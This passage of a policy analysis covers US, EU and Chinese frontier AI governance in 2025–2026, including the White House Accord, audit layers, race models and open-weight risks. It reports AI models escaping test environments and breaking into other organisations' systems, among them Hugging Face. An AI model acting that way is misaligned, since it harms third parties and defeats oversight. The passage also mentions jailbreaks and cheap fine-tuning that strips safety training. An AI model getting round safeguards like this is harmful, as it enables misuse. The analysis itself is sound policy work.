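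The Trump administration has tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those rules in court (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The department then joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which is not about frontier safety, Pillsbury reports. The White House also proposed that Congress override state AI laws, but in July the AI policy database AGORA listed the proposal as not enacted (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*). That month, National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) was still advising companies on how to meet their duties in California.

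### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It shared the model with the government and a small group of technology companies and banks. The White House then reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), which calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests, but the government examined the growth of OpenAI's access programme less closely.

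Officials spent weeks drafting a more general scheme that would have let developers submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, when executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and he said he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

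The investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that day, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary testing would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

Twelve days later Trump signed a version that BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, describes as scaled back from the draft. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), attributes America's lead to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted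 partners, and may let the government help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The tests cover only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had weak cyber skills would not qualify. By early August officials had completed the framework and were reviewing it with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026).

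### The White House Accord

Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta also reported incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". On 25 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the White House and its allies were alone in insisting that AI should speed up without government ground rules.

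Four days later Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that each company should set up:

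- Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

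The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. It mentions that laws might eventually make sense, but the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump called the document "morally binding". Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, as *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports.

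The Accord had no dates at first. In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of its leaders began work on a system for reporting breaches and hacks. At a meeting on 15 October, it gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

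On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

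Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Companies must also hire auditors a month before they need any standards to audit. Because the standards are internal, a company could pass by setting itself easy ones, unless the regular meetings produce a common minimum.

### Why the Accord may not slow development

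Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* argues that the Accord does not slow the race, because it changes neither the prize for arriving early nor the share of the danger that each developer takes into account.

Audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. If every developer doubled the share of compute it uses for safety, from 5% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 67.5%. The fall is modest partly because developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to about 59%. With less risk left to remove, each extra month of safety work removes less of it, so developers have less reason to wait.

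The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. If each month of research taught developers twice as much and their speed didn't change, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 32%. But developers would speed up until they reached the model's limit of 95% of compute, and the chance would be 44%. The extra speed would cancel about 12 of the 43 percentage points of risk reduction. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

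Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed. The Accord's meetings on standards would be a natural place to agree on a common pace, though Gan notes that even the existing meetings may raise competition law concerns.

This prediction assumes that an audit never delays the release of an AI model. If a board refused to release a model until its engineers had fixed the problems an auditor found, it would slow development, and if all six boards did this, the Accord would begin to resemble a common rule. But the Accord doesn't require a model to pass an audit before release, and a company that waited alone would fall behind the other five. Gan's model therefore gives a good reason to expect no slowdown, but because Gan does not try to measure how well the monitoring would work, it is little help in estimating how many accidents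 auditors might prevent.

### How a change in policy reaches developers

Biden's order required developers to report test results, and Trump's revocation removed that duty. No federal order or state frontier law replaced it until California's law took effect almost a year later. A reporting duty affects a developer even before anyone reads the report, because the company needs staff and records to produce it. A developer that offers the same model across the country cannot easily run separate safety processes for different states, so one state's law can shape its practice everywhere. This may be why the administration wants Congress to override state laws even though it has cancelled the federal rules.

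The government can also influence developers as a customer. In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the defence department not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the department could set rules for its use of AI. He declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Klare says essentially barred it from federal contracts. Many agencies kept using Claude, and the dispute went to court.

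In response to such disputes, a presidential memorandum of 6 June required rigorous testing of AI used for national security and banned its use for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of citizens. It also allowed the government to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly acted against administration policy. Procurement can therefore raise standards for a model's reliability while punishing its developer for limiting what customers may do with it. A rival that saw Anthropic lose contracts has a reason to set fewer limits. All this had little to do with the size of the lead, because the dispute was about who controls a weapon.

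Fines under the frontier laws are probably too small to change much at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Federal consumer law may matter more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It had opened the inquiry in the summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and might change how it designs its models.

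The FTC needed no new AI law for this, because a company that misleads customers about its safeguards may be breaking existing law. A voluntary promise can therefore gain some legal force once a company makes it publicly. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord, so he is well placed to know what the companies have promised. It is unknown whether he would use the Accord against a company that broke it.

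The law does not require much of what developers do for safety. Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only to selected partners. Several companies continued to give CAISI their models after the duty to report test results had ended. Taft expects that taking part in the voluntary tests under the June order may become normal for the industry, which is roughly what Sacks feared. These voluntary practices soften the effect of deregulation, since companies do not immediately dismiss their testers when a president revokes an order. But they are easier to drop under pressure than a law is, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they loosened parts of their own safety rules.

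### Did policy follow the gap?

The table lists the main US policy steps alongside the gap between US and Chinese AI that testers measured at about the same time. The measures differ, so they show only roughly how close China was to the US.

| Date | Step | Gap at about that time | Prediction it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden requires reports | At least 7 months and growing | Secure lead or domestic politics |
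| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | Narrower than in 2023 | Domestic politics |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Between 4 and 14 months | Fear |
| January to March 2026 | California's law takes effect, New York amends its own | About 8 months by April | Domestic politics |
| May 2026 | Trump calls off 90-day testing | About 8 months | Fear and domestic politics |
| June 2026 | Trump signs 30-day testing | About 6 months | Domestic politics |
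| September 2026 | White House Accord | About 3% | Domestic politics |
| December 2026 | Deadlines for the Accord | 18 points, on harder tests | None clearly |

The secure-lead prediction fits the evidence worst. It fits Biden's order, which came while Chinese developers were still far from matching GPT-4. But in May 2026 Trump also believed that the United States was ahead of everybody, and he treated that as a reason to avoid rules. If a government sees light regulation as the source of its lead, a larger lead can look like proof that the policy works. The December deadlines came after the gap had widened, but they only set dates for promises made in September.

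Officials' statements fit the fear prediction much better. The Action Plan and Trump's remarks in May both gave competition with China as a reason for fewer rules. But such statements are weak evidence of motive, because people who oppose regulation for other reasons can use the same argument. Sacks, for example, also thought that federal rules would hurt American companies' business and delay the benefits of AI, and Musk and Zuckerberg had their own models to release.

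The timing doesn't fit the fear prediction either. Trump revoked Biden's order a week before DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed investors, and his party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform. In the summer of 2026, news outlets ran headlines saying China had erased the American lead, and by September the gap was only 3% on one index. If fear alone set policy, the government should have removed rules that summer. Instead, it completed a testing framework and then asked companies to accept audits.

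Incidents, elections and lobbying explain the timing of most steps. The revocation followed a change of party, the June order followed Mythos, and the Accord followed the summer's break-ins, five weeks before the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation shows how close the administration was to the people it was asking to regulate themselves, though it doesn't show that the money bought a lenient agreement.

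The domestic explanation is hard to disprove, however, because some incident, election or lobbying campaign precedes almost any decision in Washington. It also explains the timing of the 2026 measures better than their weakness. Mythos may have made some kind of testing scheme likely, while worry about the lead helped to cut the testing period from 90 days to 30 and kept the scheme voluntary. The effects of lobbying and of worry about the lead are hard to separate because the lobbyists' argument was partly about China.

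A shrinking lead may even have encouraged the government to act, which none of the three predictions allows for. A narrow lead makes precautions more urgent when the danger is an attack by a rival. Klare writes that experts soon realised other companies, including some in China, had or would soon have hacking abilities like those of Mythos. The June order accordingly set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and testing new models early gives defenders more time to find and fix them.

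The US record alone is too short to show which cause matters most. Even if policy depended only on whether the gap is wide or narrow, which party holds the presidency, and whether a serious incident has just happened, there would be eight possible combinations, and the record up to September 2026 covers about three. Biden acted on safety when the gap was wide and there had been no incident comparable to those of 2026. Trump deregulated in 2025, when the gap was narrower and there had still been no such incident, then introduced voluntary measures in 2026, when the gap was narrow and several had occurred. The president's party and the gap both changed between 2023 and 2025, so comparing those years cannot separate their effects.

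The states come closest to a controlled comparison. California and New York faced the same national lead over China and the same developers as the federal government, but they added duties while it was removing them. This counts against the simple claim that a narrow lead prevents regulation. However, both states have Democratic governors, and neither is responsible for national defence, so they may have had less reason to worry about China. A better test would be a Democratic president with a narrow lead, or a Republican president with a wide lead and no recent incident.

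## How safety standards cross borders, and what countries behind the leader require

One country's standards can spread abroad in the same way that California's law can shape what a developer does in every American state. Standards also spread when one government copies another's law, or when whoever controls scarce chips or models attaches conditions to access. A country needs a large market to change what foreign companies do and a well-written law to get other governments to copy it, but it usually needs a technological lead to set conditions on access.

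### One set of safeguards for every market

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the European Union (EU) sets rules for companies worldwide without other governments' agreement. A company changes its product to enter the European market, then sells the same product elsewhere because making two versions would cost more. Customers in other countries get European safeguards that their own governments never required.

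A simplified calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a developer earns R from selling in the EU and pays K to meet the rules there. It can either apply the same safeguards everywhere and lose L in other markets, where its products would arrive later or be less useful, or keep two versions at an extra cost of D. It stays in the EU if R is greater than K plus the smaller of L and D, and it applies European safeguards everywhere only if L is smaller than D.

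Suppose a developer earns R = 100 in the EU, complying with EU rules there costs K = 20, and keeping a separate EU version costs D = 30. If using the same safeguards outside the EU would cost it L = 10, it uses them everywhere and gains 70 from the EU. If L = 50, it keeps two versions and gains 50. If L = 50 and R is only 40, it leaves the EU, because both options would lose money. A close race makes L larger, because a month's delay outside Europe costs more when a rival is a month behind. European safeguards that take time are therefore less likely to spread when competition at the frontier is tight, even if EU rules stay the same.

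Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the effect, all of which must hold:

- The jurisdiction has a large consumer market.
- It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write and enforce detailed rules.
- It has the political will to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to inelastic targets, such as consumers, who cannot move away as capital can.
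- Production is non-divisible, meaning that companies have legal, technical or economic reasons to behave the same way everywhere.

### What the EU requires and what it has postponed

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its heaviest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's cancelled order.

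A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was in force by the end of July. The table combines the Act's original schedule with dates from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

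| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to investigate and fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
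| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The long delays therefore apply to particular uses of AI, not to the rules for frontier models. One official reason was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* argues that there were other causes. It cites a Reuters report that the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the delay after large technology companies objected, and notes that the US commerce secretary had linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. The delay also failed to satisfy people who think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels only gave itself more time.

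Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

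The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Asked on 11 September about the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still gathering information in November, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

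### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier AI

The EU's market is large enough to attract the leading American developers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft have all signed the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but the EU's AI Act still binds both if they offer models in Europe. No Chinese developer has signed. A company that gives its model away earns little directly from European customers, so the threat of losing them matters less to it.

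The EU's regulatory capacity is weaker. The AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in compliance, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' stage"). The Act's most demanding duties also depend on what developers declare about themselves, according to an open letter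 that Uuk summarises.

Political will is harder to judge. The Commission kept the frontier rules on schedule and threatened recalls despite American pressure, but in the same period it postponed the high-risk rules and withdrew a proposed AI liability directive. Soares reports that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". That makes a large fine under the AI Act riskier for European governments than the Act's drafters probably expected.

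European consumers cannot move away from European law, but that doesn't help if the danger arises elsewhere. The Hugging Face intrusion began during OpenAI's own tests, not in a product sold to Europeans. A rule that takes effect when a company brings a model to market does less to control what the company does with the model beforehand, and a developer can keep its strongest model for internal research.

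How easily a company can limit a safeguard to one region depends on the safeguard. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) explain in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that separate versions are expensive when they require "early forking", a change to some basic feature early in development. Rules about training data or base model evaluation fall into this category, since few companies would pay for a second training run just to avoid following them elsewhere. A company can easily label a chatbot or filter its answers in one region only, and release dates are the easiest to vary. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from 2018 to May 2026 and reported that these companies have sometimes released models late in Europe or not at all.

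A jurisdiction with a large market but no leading developer can therefore set some of the rules for frontier AI. It can get foreign developers to write risk assessments, run evaluations and report incidents, because a company that has done this work for the EU has little reason to undo it elsewhere. The jurisdiction has much less influence over the pace of development or over systems not sold in its market. *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, an academic article written before there was much enforcement to study, argues, however, that both the AI market and the form of the EU's AI Act make a worldwide effect less likely than its supporters think.

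The EU also has less to lose from strict rules because it has no leading developer to slow down, and American companies bear most of the compliance costs. But strict rules delay its access to new models and may reduce investment.

### Copied laws and conditional access

When a government copies a law, it saves the work of writing its own and makes trade easier for companies that already comply with the original. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung identified four reasons why a government might copy EU rules: it might admire them, meet them in international negotiations, face companies that already follow them, or need to accept them in return for trade. They thought parts of the AI Act would probably spread this way, and that China was more likely than the United States to borrow from it.

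So far few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. Bologa, in *Burying the Brussels Effect*, reports that Norway is incorporating the Act while Switzerland is wary of adding similar requirements. Norway's choice is weak evidence that it admires the Act, because it belongs to the EU's single market and normally adopts the laws that govern it. Japan and South Korea passed their own AI laws, which put more weight on innovation. Some of the reluctance to copy the Act may come from doubts about its quality. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* finds that the Act covers deliberate misuse of AI unevenly, and argues that other countries will not treat a law as a model unless it deals well with the most serious risks. Even a faithful copy achieves little in a country where nobody can evaluate a frontier model.

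Conditional access works faster because it needs no legislation. A supplier offers chips or a model, and the buyer accepts rules on security or use in return. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, it decided which foreign organisations could use the model to find flaws in their own software. By June 2026 the programme had about 150 members in more than 15 countries. One was the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is responsible for defending against such models and needed an American company's permission to use one.

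This leverage weakens as soon as buyers have a substitute, such as a Chinese open-weight model that is a few months older. Suppliers can also use it for purposes other than safety. The American offer of tariff relief in exchange for looser digital rules also set a condition on access, and it pushed European standards down. Export controls on chips use the same leverage against China.

### What China requires and what its laboratories publish

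China regulated chatbots about a year before the AI Act became law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China but not to research or internal use. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures forbid content such as incitement to overthrow the state. Since September 2025, further rules have required labels on AI-generated material.

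A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, illustrates how the assessment works. The developer needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those used in the test. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese politics, culture and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those used in the test. This second requirement stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. No American federal rule requires a comparable test before release.

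The Chinese test, however, is mainly about content. China has relied more on guidance for catastrophic dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control but carries no penalties. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk management framework for frontier models. Much like the safety frameworks of American developers, it uses "red lines" for dangers that a developer must not accept and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

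Published results lag behind these documents. Anthropic reports that three of 13 laboratories had published results and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It doesn't name the 13 or explain what counted as a published result, and its figures don't cover private testing. Some lack of published results is to be expected because Chinese developers submit their assessments to a regulator, not the public, although the required tests would reveal little about biological weapons.

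In tests published in September 2025, CAISI directly measured how often AI models complied with malicious requests when it used a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards). DeepSeek's R1-0528, released that May, complied with 94% of the requests, against 8% for American models. The difference is very large, but it concerns one jailbreak and one Chinese company's model, and CAISI is part of the government of a rival country, the United States.

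In a *Nature* paper on R1, also from September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that jailbreaks could defeat it. They rated the service as much safer when an external risk-control system screened requests and answers. That safeguard fits the Chinese rules, which regulate the public service more than the model. But anyone who downloads the model can run it without the external system, so CAISI's result is the better guide to what a malicious user could do.

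Later tests had similar results. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed far more often than American frontier models to refuse CBRN requests. With CAISI's July result for GLM-5.2 on biological questions, tests have now found the same weakness in models from three Chinese developers. Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of researchers in Chinese laboratories worry about safety, but finds that this concern has not yet brought safety practices there up to the level of American laboratories.

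Many Chinese observers see American safety standards as part of the competition. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a coordinated pause on 4 June, three days after filing to go public, and released two stronger models five days later. Like some American critics, the Fudan analysts think a pause would protect Anthropic's lead. They also note that American developers were putting their systems on classified military networks, where outsiders cannot check them. These are fair reasons to distrust a standard that the leader proposes and the follower must accept, but the analysis doesn't discuss the findings about Chinese models.

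The race models predict that a follower will take fewer precautions, and the published test results are consistent with that. But simpler explanations also fit the results. Chinese developers have less compute for everything, including safety work, and their government checks political content first.

### Why open weights escape national rules

A government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model from computers around the world. The Commission's strongest power is therefore of little use against a model like GLM-5.2 once people have downloaded it.

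Users can also remove the safeguards cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to both an open model and a closed one, which they accessed through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Unlike the developer of an open model, OpenAI can watch how customers use that service and shut out those who abuse it.

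The AI Act does little to regulate such changes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, that is about 3 × 10²⁴. Retraining a model of 100 billion parameters on 25,000 tokens of harmful text takes 1.5 × 10¹⁶ calculations, at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. This is about 200 million times less than the limit. Gomes points out that the most dangerous modifications are the ones regulators don't see. Smaller models may also start out below the 10²⁵ threshold.

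A strict standard in the leading country therefore protects the world only until a follower publishes an equally capable model. If the follower is six months behind and releases open weights with weak safeguards, American safeguards on a dangerous ability give defenders about six months to fix software or prepare in other ways. A larger national lead would give them more time, whether or not developers use the lead to slow down.

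Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models can move the danger instead of reducing it. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and if they are denied open ones, they may turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies or suppliers outside Western rules. His evidence shows that people evade restrictions on chips and on workplace chatbots, but not how many would get hold of a dangerous model if no developer had published one. He proposes building checks into the chips that run the models, which would leave the models open but would take years to reach existing hardware.

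The problem could shrink even without new rules. Anthropic observed in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary, which would give Chinese regulators more control over those models. But Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 a month later.

### The retreat at the G7 and the AI summits

International declarations focused much less on safety in 2025. In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct that covered biological threats and models able to copy themselves. Its *Statement on AI for Prosperity* of June 2025 does not contain the word "safety" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The statement is about economic growth, energy supply and helping small businesses adopt AI.

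The international AI summits also shifted away from safety. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, in 2023, and Seoul hosted the second in 2024. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, governments and companies announced large investments, the American vice president criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name some months later.

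Kraus attributes much of this to the Trump administration, whose influence on other governments came partly from American leadership in AI. A leading country can export looser standards as well as strict ones, especially when its allies want to avoid a trade dispute. Competition with China was another cause. DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed investors two weeks before the Paris summit. But France had begun to plan a summit about opportunity, and to question European liability rules, before Trump won the 2024 election.

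Counting how often a word appears in a declaration is a crude way to measure policy. Safety institutes continued joint testing in 2025, and Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI. Few of the earlier declarations had been binding, so governments gave up less than the change in language suggests. India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 kept the emphasis on development, made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes, and produced no binding limits on frontier models.

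The incidents of summer 2026 brought AI safety back into diplomacy, but without US support. Finland and Norway proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries signed the initiative, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The EU backed it, while Trump dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". After his party lost both chambers of Congress in November, European officials renewed their efforts to reach a global agreement.

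### Does being ahead lead to looser rules?

The table compares the three jurisdictions in late 2026.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in frontier models | Leader | Far behind | Some months behind |
| Binding rules | State laws on disclosure and incident reports | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | Assessment and registration of public services |
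| Catastrophic risks | Voluntary federal tests and audits | Part of the binding duties | Mostly guidance |
| Direction since 2025 | Federal duties removed, then voluntary measures added | Frontier rules kept, high-risk rules delayed | New labelling duties and revised guidance |

How countries rank by the strictness of their AI rules depends on which danger the rules are meant to prevent. The United States, the leader, appears to have the loosest national rules and the jurisdiction furthest behind the strictest, but China does not fit neatly between them. It is stricter than the United States about what a chatbot may say to the public but, much like the United States, leaves catastrophic risks to voluntary measures.

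Japan, South Korea and California are further exceptions to the pattern of places behind the leader regulating more strictly. Japan and South Korea are also well behind the United States, but they chose light rules. California has stricter rules than the federal government, though it is home to most of the leading American developers. Europe also had reasons to regulate that have nothing to do with AI. Bradford explains that common rules were the EU's main tool for building a single market, and that the EU's small budget leaves the Commission few other ways to act.

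A government's hopes for its own developers may affect its support for AI rules more than its distance from the frontier does. In 2022 France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. The French developer Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs could kill the company. By the end of that year France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models. France was still far behind the United States, but it now had a company it hoped would catch up. ChatGPT had also changed the politics of AI by then, so Mistral cannot explain the whole reversal. Still, the case suggests that the EU's rules might face more resistance within Europe if Europe came closer to the lead.

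## When leading and following states can agree on limits

France turned against strict rules once it had a company that might catch up. Governments face a similar temptation when they negotiate AI limits with each other, because those limits affect which country stays ahead.

The leading state gives up more than the follower by stopping, because it expects to win if the race continues. But a limit may keep the follower in second place permanently, and if the agreement lets the follower catch up, the leader loses its lead.

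Each side must also be able to detect a breach in time to respond. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, both countries agree to stop, and the follower secretly continues at full speed. If the follower can progress without the leader's models, it catches up in about six months, so the leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme before then. With a two-month lead, it would have only two months. A larger lead therefore makes slow inspections easier for the leader to accept, but it doesn't help the follower, because a leader that cheats pulls further ahead from the first day. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model had a related problem, since joint pacing could break down if they noticed cheating too late.

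### A pact in which the leader shares technology

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes an agreement that needs no world government to enforce it. The follower gives up the most dangerous research, and in return the leader shares other discoveries.

In the model, two states build up AI knowledge in steps, and the leader starts some steps ahead. A state that does research has a fixed chance of gaining a step in each period, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any new step at the frontier may be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

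Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it advances a step, it shares one older step with the follower, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader keeps a discovery to itself or the follower starts its own research, the pact ends and both states go back to acting as they would have without it. The leader benefits because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one state is experimenting and it has already tested what it shares.

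### Why the gap must be of middling size

Whether the pact holds depends on what each state could expect from a race. In one of the paper's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of gaining a step in each period, and each new step has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Winning brings a gain of 1 per period and losing brings a loss of 4, measured in units of the cost of one period's research.

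Stafford and Trager report which side would break the pact at each gap. The values in the table come from applying the model's rules to their example, and they exclude what each state earns from knowledge it already has. The leader's values apply when it has made a discovery and must decide whether to share it.

| Gap in steps | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower: pact or race | Leader: pact or race | Result |
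|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 or 1.7 | 26.8 or 23.7 | Follower races |
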